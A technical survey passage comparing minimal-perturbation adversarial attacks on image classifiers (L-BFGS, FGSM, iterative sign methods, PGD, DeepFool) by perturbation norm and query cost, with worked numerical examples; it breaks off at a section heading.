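# Minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks on neural classifiers, compared by perturbation size and query cost

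## Perturbation size, query cost and the two kinds of attack

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers have known since 2013 that a very small change to the input, often too faint for a person to see, can make the classifier return a wrong label. The change is called a perturbation, the changed input is called an adversarial example, and a procedure for finding such changes is called an attack. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a classifier labels "whale" and, with a faint perturbation added, labels "turtle".

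Minimal-perturbation attacks look for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. Researchers compare these attacks by the size of the perturbation and the number of times the attacker has to run the model to find it. Papers measure both in several incompatible ways, so figures from different papers often can't be compared directly.

### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list x of d numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For the 32-by-32-pixel colour images in the standard test set CIFAR-10, d is 3,072. The network computes one score per class from x, called the logits f_1(x), ..., f_C(x), and predicts the class with the highest score. A final softmax step converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order.

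If y is the true class, the margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − (the largest f_k(x) among the other classes k).

The margin is positive when the classifier is correct and negative when it is wrong. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) describes a classifier as dividing the input space into regions, each with a single label. The decision boundary, where the two highest scores are equal, separates these regions, and a minimal perturbation is the smallest change that moves x across the boundary.

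Most attacks use the input gradient to find a perturbation. Training a network involves differentiating a loss (a number that is high when the answer is wrong) with respect to the network's weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss or margin with respect to the input, which gives d numbers, one for the effect of each input entry. This requires access to the model's parameters, and attacks with that access are called white-box attacks. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, consider the black-box setting more realistic because attackers rarely know a system's internals, but they recommend white-box tests for measuring the worst case.

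### Four ways to measure a perturbation

Write δ for the perturbation, so that the changed input is x + δ. Four norms are in common use. For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) they come out as follows:

- l0, the number of changed entries: 2
- l1, the sum of the absolute changes: 0.7
- l2, the Euclidean length: 0.5
- l-infinity, the largest single change: 0.4

Strictly speaking, l0 is not a norm, because doubling δ leaves it unchanged, but it is commonly called one. It can count either changed pixels or changed entries of δ. *FocusBranch* (2026), a work on proving networks robust, counts pixels, so a pixel whose three colour values all change counts once instead of three times.

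Perturbation sizes under different norms are not comparable. A typical l-infinity limit of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to eight steps on the usual 256-step scale, while an l0 limit of 8 lets only eight values change, but by any amount. All four norms are also only rough measures of what a person would notice. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) calls the choice of distance a difficult question and uses these norms mainly for consistency with earlier work.

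### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

A minimum-norm attack tries to solve

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

Here ‖δ‖_p is the chosen norm, "argmax" picks out the class with the highest score, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. A fixed-budget attack starts from a size limit ε, set in advance, and tries to solve

minimise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

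L can be any function that is low when the model is wrong, such as the margin. (Many papers write the same problem as maximising the training loss.) Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class.

The minimum-norm problem is the harder of the two to solve. Its misclassification condition is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot work on it directly (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024, *AttackBench*). Much of the work on these attacks has gone into getting around this.

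To put both kinds of attack on one scale, Cinà and colleagues run each fixed-budget attack in their benchmark repeatedly at different values of ε. They start from a small budget, 1/255 for l-infinity, and double it after each failure (or halve it after each success) until they have one budget that fails and one that works. Then they bisect the interval between the two. If the attack fails at 1/255 and 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, three of the ten search steps have been used, and the remaining seven shrink the interval's width from 2/255 to 1/64 of 1/255. The ten runs have to share the computation allowed for one, so each run is short and may fail at a budget where a longer run would have succeeded.

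### Why a measured distance is an upper bound

If an attack finds a perturbation of length 0.5 that causes an error, the true minimum is at most 0.5, but it may be 0.49 or 0.05. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, since the search may have missed a harmful perturbation. In the budget search, the classifier may therefore still be vulnerable at the lower end of the interval, where the attack failed.

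To get a guarantee, Carlini and colleagues ran a similar bisection with Reluplex, a solver that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. Their network had only about 20,000 weights and was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, yet just 38 of the 90 l-infinity runs on the ordinary version finished. In the finished runs, the perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative gradient method, differed from the proven minimum by 11.6% on average. In many individual cases, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the smallest perturbation the attack had found. Gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, in the most extreme cases after first moving away from the nearest adversarial example. Random starting steps did not help much.

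Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, got closer to the exact minimum distance by taking the best result from a pool of seven methods, one of them plain random noise. On networks of 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, the pool's average l-infinity distance was 4.1% above the exact one for MNIST and 2.2% above it for CIFAR-10. These averages exclude the 12% of MNIST examples and 16% of CIFAR-10 examples for which the exact solver did not reach an optimum. The whole computation took about 45,000 core-hours. The small gaps are encouraging, but the networks were small and the CIFAR-10 ones were at most 56% accurate, so the result may not hold for a large or heavily defended model.

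Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units (which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero). All known methods for deciding this have running times that grow exponentially in the worst case, which makes the exact minimum perturbation hard to compute for large models.

Methods that need less computation give only a lower bound on the distance, called a certificate. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three main families: formal verification, randomized smoothing (which classifies many noisy copies of the input) and networks whose design limits how fast their outputs can change. An attack alone gives only an upper bound, so the true distance lies between the certificate and the size of the perturbation the attack finds. *Incremental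 Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) treats narrowing that interval as a standard task.

### From single distances to a curve

Distances for many inputs combine into the robustness-perturbation curve. If d(x) is the distance an attack finds for input x, then

ρ(ε) = the share of inputs with d(x) > ε.

An input the model already misclassifies has distance 0, so ρ(0) is the ordinary accuracy. For five images with distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the curve starts at 80%, is at 60% for ε = 0.3, drops to 20% at ε = 0.5 and reaches zero at ε = 0.9.

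A minimum-norm attack yields the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε from one run per input, while a fixed-budget attack yields only the point at its own ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ideal curve, built from the true minimal distances, from the empirical curve that an attack produces. An attack cannot find a distance shorter than the true minimum, so the empirical curve lies on or above the ideal one, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. They also found pairs of defended models whose curves cross, meaning that the more robust model at one budget is the less robust one at another, which robust accuracy at a single ε cannot show.

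### What counts as a query

A forward pass runs the model from input to logits, and a backward pass runs through it in reverse to compute a gradient. In white-box attacks, a query is either a forward or a backward pass. Scionis and colleagues add the two counts together, so 500 steps of an ordinary gradient attack count as 1,000 queries. A paper that counts only steps or gradient computations would report 500. In black-box attacks, a query is one request for the model's output. The attacker can't run backward passes, so anyone who wants a gradient has to estimate it from many such requests.

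Step counts can be misleading even for white-box attacks, because one step can use several queries. Cinà and colleagues list restarts and internal tuning loops among the causes. Some code for the Carlini–Wagner attack differentiates two logits separately and so runs two backward passes where one would do. For l2 DeepFool on CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues report that one software library's version used 256 forward and 255 backward passes, while another's used 269 forward and 1,341 backward.

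An attack that uses fewer queries can still take longer to run. In the same l2 tests, the DDN attack used 1,996 passes and took 278 seconds, while APGD, a fixed-budget attack run with the budget search, used 1,530 passes and took 709 seconds. The advantage of query counts is that they do not depend on the hardware.

### The linear case

For one kind of classifier a single forward and a single backward pass are enough to find the exact minimum. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with an error when f falls below zero, and suppose f(x) is positive. To reach the boundary, δ must satisfy w·δ = −f(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a perturbation of a given size can do:

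|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. Putting f(x) on the left and dividing gives

‖δ‖_p ≥ |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

Some δ always achieves equality, so the right-hand side is the minimal distance, as long as the resulting point is a valid input. The dual of l2 is l2 itself, and l1 and l-infinity are each other's duals. For w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10 the results are:

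| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Minimal size | Minimal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 (l-infinity) | 2.5 | (0, −2.5) |
| l2 | 5 (l2) | 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) |
| l-infinity | 7 (l1) | 1.43 | (−1.43, −1.43) |

The last column explains why attacks for different norms move in different directions. Under an l-infinity limit every entry has its own allowance ε, and using it up in one entry takes nothing from the others. The best policy is to move every entry by the full ε in whichever direction lowers f. Entry i then contributes ε|w_i| to the fall, however small w_i is, and only the sign of the weight matters:

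δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖_1) sign(w).

Under l2 the entries share one allowance and large changes are disproportionately expensive, so it pays to move each entry in proportion to its weight. That is a step straight along the gradient, which for a linear function is w:

δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖_2²) w.

Under l1, the attacker puts the whole allowance on the entry with the largest weight. The l0 count has no dual norm, but the linear problem is still easy to solve. *FocusBranch* gives the largest decrease that one pixel can cause in a linear function, which comes from setting each of the pixel's colour values to whichever end of its permitted range lowers the function. An attacker can then change the pixels in order, largest decrease first, until f drops below zero.

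With several classes there is one such boundary for each wrong class, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the distance to each and take the smallest. The nearest boundary is not always the runner-up's. For example, if the runner-up trails by 2 points and its weight difference has dual norm 1, its boundary is 2 away, while the boundary of a class that trails by 3 points with a dual norm of 3 is 1 away.

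Defenders use the same inequality in verification programs. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to calculate how far a linear bound on the network's output can fall within a given ε. Real networks are not linear, but a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions. Within a region, the input gradient of the margin takes the place of w, and the formula is exact only if the perturbed input stays in the region where it started.

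### A worked example in two dimensions

A small curved example makes the difference visible. Let

f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂²,

with starting point (0.5, 0.5), an error whenever f is below 0, and no limits on the range of the inputs. The boundary is an ellipse that reaches 2 along the first axis and 1 along the second. At the start f is 2.75 and its gradient is (−1, −4), so the second coordinate has four times the effect of the first. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is the same everywhere, with −2 and −8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

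The exact l-infinity minimum is 2/√5 − 0.5, or about 0.394. Among all points whose coordinates have each moved by at most t, f is lowest at the corner (0.5 + t, 0.5 + t), so the minimum t solves 5(0.5 + t)² = 4.

For l2, the shortest line to the ellipse meets it at a right angle. Solving for this numerically gives the point (0.568, 0.959). The perturbation is (0.068, 0.459), nearly all of it in the second coordinate, and its length is about 0.464.

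The linear formula, with w replaced by the gradient at the starting point, gives 2.75/√17 ≈ 0.667 for l2 and 2.75/5 = 0.55 for l-infinity. These perturbations are too long by about 44% and 39%, respectively, because f falls increasingly steeply toward the boundary.

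## 2013–2017: L-BFGS and the gradient-sign methods

The first attack on deep image classifiers was a minimum-norm attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest l2 perturbation that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label t. To get around the non-differentiable misclassification condition, they replaced it with a penalty:

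minimise c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

L is the training loss for the label t, which is low when the network assigns t a high probability. The last condition is the box constraint. The weight c sets how heavily the objective penalizes perturbation size. If c is too high, the optimal solution leaves the image almost unchanged and the attack fails, while if c is too low, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large perturbation. The right value varies between images, so the attack has to search for it.

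A one-dimensional case shows how the search goes. Suppose there are two classes and a perturbation of length r lowers the margin from 2 to 2 − r. The loss for the wrong class is then log(1 + e^(2 − r)), and the attack succeeds once r passes 2. Starting from one value of c that works and one that fails, bisection gives:

| c | Best r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.20 | works |
| 0.7 | 1.15 | fails |
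| 0.4 | 2.41 | works |
| 0.55 | 1.80 | fails |
| 0.475 | 2.10 | works |

The search converges on c = 0.5, where r is exactly 2. Szegedy and colleagues describe looking for the smallest c that works, but because c multiplies the length of r, the largest such c gives the closest image. They note that the penalty method would be exact if the loss were convex, but a network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

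### Curvature from past gradients

Every row of that table is a complete optimisation problem, which Szegedy and colleagues solved with a box-constrained version of L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a quasi-Newton method. Newton's method finds its step s by solving Hs = −g, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian, so it takes short steps in directions where the gradient changes quickly and long steps where it changes slowly. For a CIFAR-10 image, however, H has 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million.

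A quasi-Newton method estimates the curvature from gradients that it has to compute anyway. In the curved example f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂², the gradient is (−1, −4) at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −4.8) at (0.5, 0.6). Moving the second coordinate by 0.1 changed the second gradient entry by −0.8. The ratio is −8, which is the Hessian's second diagonal entry, and nobody had to compute a second derivative to get it. L-BFGS stores a handful of recent moves with the gradient changes that went with them, and builds an approximate Newton step from those without ever writing down H. (It normally skips a pair with negative curvature, like this one, because it needs a bowl-shaped approximation with a lowest point to aim for.)

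### What the L-BFGS attack found and what it cost

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distortion needed to reduce training accuracy to zero was 0.058 for one small sigmoid network trained on MNIST and 0.065 for another. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so multiplying by √784 = 28 converts these figures to l2 lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8. The highest figure, 0.14, came from a linear classifier with extreme weight decay, which already misclassified 20% of the test set. On AlexNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, the average over 64 examples was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual 256-step scale.

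Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, produced an error rate of only 5% on the first of the two sigmoid networks.

The paper gives no running time or query count. Each L-BFGS iteration needs at least one forward and one backward pass, so trying ten values of c with 50 iterations each would take at least 1,000 queries, counting each pass as one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later timed the attack on a 2015 laptop at more than 2 seconds per image for a small MNIST network and more than 50 seconds for NIN, a CIFAR-10 network. They report no L-BFGS figures for their two ImageNet networks.

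### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, wanted adversarial examples cheap enough to use during training, which the L-BFGS search had made impractical. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single formula:

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

L is the training loss for the true label y, so the step raises the loss. Every entry moves by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. The l-infinity solution for a linear classifier moves in the same direction, but it calculates the step size from the margin, whereas FGSM is a fixed-budget attack in which the attacker chooses ε beforehand. FGSM takes one forward and one backward pass, or two queries.

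The fast gradient sign method relies on small changes to many inputs adding up to a large change in the output. In a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the perturbation ε sign(w) changes each input by at most ε but changes the score by εmn, which grows with n. For CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072), with ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, the score changes by about 0.96. If the weights all have the same magnitude and the signs of the perturbation are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical change is only about 0.017, smaller by a factor of √n. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks are linear enough to show the same effect, since designers choose components such as ReLU units partly because near-linear functions are easy to train.

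FGSM gives the most damaging perturbation of its size for logistic regression, because the model is linear. A logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the perturbed images at ε = 0.25. At the same ε on all ten MNIST digits, FGSM caused 99.9% errors on a shallow softmax classifier. It caused 89.4% errors on a maxout network (a deep network with piecewise-linear units), whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but the images were preprocessed, so this ε is not on the 0-to-1 scale.

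These are high error rates, but the perturbations are large. When every entry moves by ε, the root mean square distortion is also ε (before any clipping to the valid range), so the MNIST figure to set beside L-BFGS's 0.058 to 0.065 is 0.25. The networks were different, which makes this a rough comparison. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran both attacks on the same networks and measured the l2 length of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's own length:

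| Network | L-BFGS size | L-BFGS time | FGSM size | FGSM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.25 | over 4 s | 1.0 | 0.02 s |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.12 | over 2 s | 0.39 | 0.01 s |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.039 | over 7 s | 0.13 | 0.05 s |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.024 | over 50 s | 0.12 | 0.18 s |

FGSM was at least 140 times faster than L-BFGS, but its perturbations were three to five times larger in l2 norm. Part of the difference in size comes from the experimental set-up. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one ε for each network, the smallest that fooled it on 90% of the images, so an easily fooled image got the same ε as a hard one. The sign step also isn't designed to keep the l2 norm small.

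### How linear the networks are

The success of FGSM is some evidence for the linear explanation, but later measurements complicate it. For example, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact linear pieces of a network along a line. An image and its FGSM example lay in different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

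Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had instead moved in a straight line between images and their adversarial examples, and found that the target class's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible because a line made of many short segments can still be nearly straight overall. For an attacker, whether the sign step points in a useful direction depends on the overall trend, and the bends determine the error in a one-step estimate of the distance.

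### The sign step on the curved example

In the two-dimensional example, both entries of the gradient at the starting point are negative, so the sign step goes along (1, 1). The l-infinity minimum lies on that line, so the step reaches the boundary at the minimal size, 0.394. Its l2 length is √2 times that, about 0.558, which is about 20% longer than the l2 minimum of 0.464 because the step moves both coordinates equally, although the second has four times the effect of the first at the starting point.

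Running FGSM with a preset ε tests only whether that one size succeeds, so it does not find the smallest size that works along this line, 0.394. At ε = 0.3 the function is still 0.8 and the attack fails. At ε = 0.5 it is −1 and the attack succeeds, with a perturbation 27% larger than necessary. The linear formula chooses its own size, but it moves 0.55 along the same line and overshoots by even more.

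Trying several sizes along the line would fix this, provided the direction is right. The direction is right here because neither gradient entry changes sign on the way to the boundary. Now take

g(x) = 1 − x₂ + 2(x₁ − 0.1)²,

starting from (0, 0), with an error when g falls below zero and no limits on the inputs. The gradient at the start is (−0.4, −1), so the sign step again goes along (1, 1). But raising x₁ only helps up to 0.1, and after that it does harm. Along the line, g never falls below 0.775, so FGSM fails at every ε. The boundary is nevertheless at distance 1, for instance at the point (0.1, 1). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this kind of failure in real networks: on some datasets FGSM could not fool the classifier on every image even with a very large ε.

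### The basic iterative method

An attacker can avoid the problem by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y))).

After each step, Clip limits every pixel value to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. On the 0-to-255 scale, a pixel that starts at 250 with ε = 8 can end up anywhere from 242 to 255.

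On g, with a step size of 0.05, both coordinates reach 0.1 after two iterations. The first gradient entry is then zero, so x₁ stays at 0.1 while x₂ continues to the boundary at 1.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε iterations, enough to move the original image to the edge of the allowed box. This takes 10 iterations, or 20 queries, for ε = 8, and 20 iterations, or 40 queries, for ε = 16. They tested the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved the accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest value they tried. Increasing ε had almost no further effect until about 32, after which accuracy slowly fell towards zero as the noise wiped out the image content. The iterative method did better than FGSM for ε below 48 and then stopped improving.

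The nearly constant accuracy suggests that ε = 2 would have been enough for many of the images that the classifier got wrong under FGSM at ε = 32. A preset size can therefore be a loose upper bound on the minimal perturbation.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the iterated sign step as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and added a random start. For l-infinity, one run goes like this:

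1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every entry of the image.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current point, with one forward and one backward pass.
3. Move every entry by α in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set by clipping each entry to within ε of its original value and to the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

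The same scheme works for other norms. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general update, which steps in the steepest direction for the chosen norm, then projects the perturbation onto the ball of radius ε. For l2, the steepest direction is the gradient divided by its length, and projection scales down any perturbation longer than ε without changing its direction. With ε = 0.25, l2 projection takes (0.3, −0.4) to (0.15, −0.2), while l-infinity projection takes it to (0.25, −0.25).

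On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. The table below gives the accuracy of a network they adversarially trained on PGD examples. The query counts assume two passes per step.

| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 1,600 | 90.4% |
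| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 4,000 | 89.3% |

On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, a similarly trained network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten points.

Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, and the directions from the original image to these points were nearly at right angles to one another. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss. Restarts can still help, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the label of an image near the boundary. In the MNIST table, 20 starts lowered accuracy by 2.8 points at 40 steps.

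Step size also affects the result. Forty steps of 0.01 can move an entry by at most 0.4, but the allowed interval is 0.6 wide, so an entry that starts at one end can't reach the other. A hundred steps can take it there, which may account for some of the difference between the two single-start rows, if the step size stayed the same. With large steps, an entry jumps back and forth across its best value. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that iterated sign attacks without restarts were highly sensitive to step size. They drew the step size at random and reported better results than ordinary PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation. Later versions of PGD adjust the step size automatically.

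### Searching over sizes

PGD is still a fixed-budget attack. Its objective is to maximize the loss inside the box, regardless of perturbation size, so its final perturbation often lies at or near the edge even when a much smaller one would succeed. To estimate a minimal distance, the attacker has to search over ε.

Carlini and Wagner did this for both FGSM and the iterated sign attack, with a step of 1/256 for the latter, and recorded the smallest ε that produced a chosen wrong label. Their average l-infinity sizes, counting only successful attacks, were:

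| Test | FGSM size | FGSM success | Iterated size | Iterated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, easiest target | 0.22 | 100% | 0.14 | 100% |
| MNIST, random target | 0.26 | 42% | 0.19 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, easiest target | 0.015 | 99% | 0.0078 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, random target | 0.029 | 51% | 0.014 | 100% |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 0.004 | 100% | 0.004 | 100% |
| ImageNet, random target | 0.064 | 2% | 0.01 | 99% |

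With the easiest target, iterating cut the perturbation size by about a third on MNIST and by half on CIFAR-10. With a random target, FGSM often failed even with the search, because for many images the one line it searches never enters the target's region. Its averages for random targets also make it look better than it was, since they leave out the images where it failed. The tie on ImageNet probably means little, because a change of 0.004 is one step on the 256-step scale, which left hardly any room for one attack to beat the other.

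The search over ε takes far fewer queries with FGSM than with an iterated attack. FGSM's direction does not depend on ε, so one gradient serves for every size, and each further size needs only one forward pass. Ten sizes take about 12 queries. An iterated attack follows a different path for each ε and has to start again, so ten sizes with 40 steps each take 800 queries. Some software runs this search automatically. In *Foolbox* (2017), a Python library of attacks, the iterated sign attack tunes its own step size to find the smallest perturbation.

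Heavy versions of PGD are slow to repeat for each ε. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that PGD-10k took about 18 hours on one GPU to attack 500 CIFAR-10 images at a single ε. A long run of the Carlini–Wagner attack took 55 hours but gave the robust accuracy at every ε, so PGD was faster for up to three values of ε and slower for four or more.

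## 2015–2016: DeepFool

DeepFool finds small perturbations without searching over ε or c. It calculates where the decision boundary would be if the classifier were linear, moves there, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues developed it because FGSM gave only a coarse estimate of the minimal perturbation and the L-BFGS attack was too slow for large datasets.

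### The update for two classes

With two classes, the sign of a single function f decides the label. Close to the current point xᵢ, f is approximately linear:

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r.

The points where the right-hand side is zero form the linearised boundary, a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The shortest r that reaches it is the l2 solution for a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of w:

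rᵢ = −(f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²) ∇f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.

The step projects xᵢ onto the linearised boundary. If the label has changed at xᵢ₊₁, the attack stops. Otherwise it linearises f again at xᵢ₊₁ and takes another step. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

If f flattens out on the way to the boundary, every step falls short. For example, if f(x) = (2 − x)² − 1 and the input starts at 0, the nearest boundary is at 1. f starts at 3 with a slope of −4, so the first step goes to 0.75. The next two reach 0.975 and 0.9997, and in exact arithmetic the label would never change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02, which here moves the input to 1.0197, just across the boundary. The version in the CleverHans attack library also limits the number of iterations and has a criterion to prevent vanishing updates, according to the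 *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

### One step on the curved example

The two-dimensional example f(x) = 4 − x₁² − 4x₂² has the opposite problem, because f gets steeper on the way to the boundary. At (0.5, 0.5), f is 2.75 and the gradient is (−1, −4), with squared length 17. The step is

(2.75/17) × (1, 4) = (0.162, 0.647),

which leads to (0.662, 1.147). There f is −1.70, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. The perturbation has the length that the linear formula gave, 0.667, or 44% more than the minimum of 0.464. Multiplying by 1.02 makes it 0.680.

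Nearly all of the excess comes from the step's length, because its direction is almost right. Shortening the perturbation along the direction (1, 4) until f is zero gives the point (0.613, 0.952), at a distance of 0.466, less than half a percent above the minimum. An attacker can find this point by bisection, with one forward pass per trial. Ten trials narrow the interval from 0.667 to less than 0.001, so the attack takes 13 queries in total: a forward and a backward pass for the step, a forward pass to check the label, and ten for the bisection. The original algorithm does not shorten the perturbation this way.

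### Newton's method without second derivatives

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the two-class update is Newton's method for solving an equation, applied to one equation in many unknowns. To see this, look at f only along the line that runs from xᵢ against the gradient:

φ(t) = f(xᵢ − t∇f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂).

At t = 0, φ equals f(xᵢ) and its slope is −‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂. Newton's method for finding a zero of φ therefore moves t by −φ/φ′ = f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂, which is the length of DeepFool's step.

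DeepFool needs only first derivatives because it searches for a point where f is zero, and the derivative of f is the gradient. The Newton step behind L-BFGS also needs the Hessian, which is the derivative of the gradient, because minimising a function means finding where its gradient is zero.

It still converges as fast as a second-order method. If the iteration on the curved example continued after the label changed, the values of f would be 2.75, −1.70, −0.13 and −0.001. Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, give conditions for this. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved and that its length never falls below μ. If

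q = L|f(x₀)| / (2μ²)

is less than 1, and the conditions hold in a large enough region around the start, then |f| after k steps is at most (2μ²/L) q^(2^k). The exponent doubles at every step, so for q = 0.5 the last factor goes from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.004.

The iteration can converge quickly to a boundary point that is not the nearest one. On the curved example, the continued iteration ends at (0.633, 0.949), which is 0.468 from the start, slightly farther than the cut-back point. Polyak and Tremba note that one equation in many unknowns generally has many solutions and that their method may not find the one closest to the start. They leave an algorithm for finding the closest solution to future work. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) likewise describes the iterates as approaching a set of solutions.

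In *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010), the standard version of this method, the normal flow algorithm, runs until its steps become very short, by which time the point is close to the boundary. DeepFool instead stops at the first change of label, however far past the boundary the point is.

Polyak and Tremba also shorten the step when ‖∇f‖² is less than L|f|, because f then curves too much for the linear estimate to be safe. In the curved example, L is 8, ‖∇f‖² is 17 and L|f| is 22, so the rule applies. The shortened step is one eighth of the gradient, (0.125, 0.5). Its length is 0.515, only 11% above the minimum. They use the rule to secure convergence rather than to keep perturbations small. The rule needs a value for L, which is hard to get for a deep network, although one version of their algorithm adjusts its estimate of L as it runs.

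### Several classes

With more than two classes, DeepFool applies the nearest-boundary rule for linear classifiers to the linearised boundaries. Let y be the label that the network gives to the original image. At each iteration the attack computes, for every other class k,

fₖ′ = fₖ(xᵢ) − f_y(xᵢ), wₖ′ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇f_y(xᵢ).

The distance to the linearised boundary of class k is |fₖ′| / ‖wₖ′‖₂. If l is the class with the smallest distance, the step is

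rᵢ = (|f_l′| / ‖w_l′‖₂²) w_l′.

The chosen class can change between iterations as the gradients change. Part of the perturbation then moves the input towards a boundary that it never crosses.

Here y is the predicted label, which may already be wrong. Wiyatno and colleagues note that moving a misclassified image to the nearest boundary might correct the mistake.

Most of DeepFool's queries come from comparing classes. Each iteration takes one forward pass and, if the code differentiates each fₖ′ separately, one backward pass per wrong class. With ten classes, two iterations and a final check of the label take 21 queries. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they would take 2,001. CleverHans lets the user limit the number of classes tested, and a limit of ten, including the original class, brings the count back to 21. Testing fewer classes carries a small risk of missing the nearest boundary, which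 can belong to a class with a fairly low score.

DeepFool is untargeted because this rule determines which wrong class it moves toward. Fixing k in advance would aim it at a particular label. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) mentions earlier work that estimated distances with a single step of a targeted version. Without a check that the label has changed after that step, the result is only an estimate and may be below the true minimum.

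### Other norms

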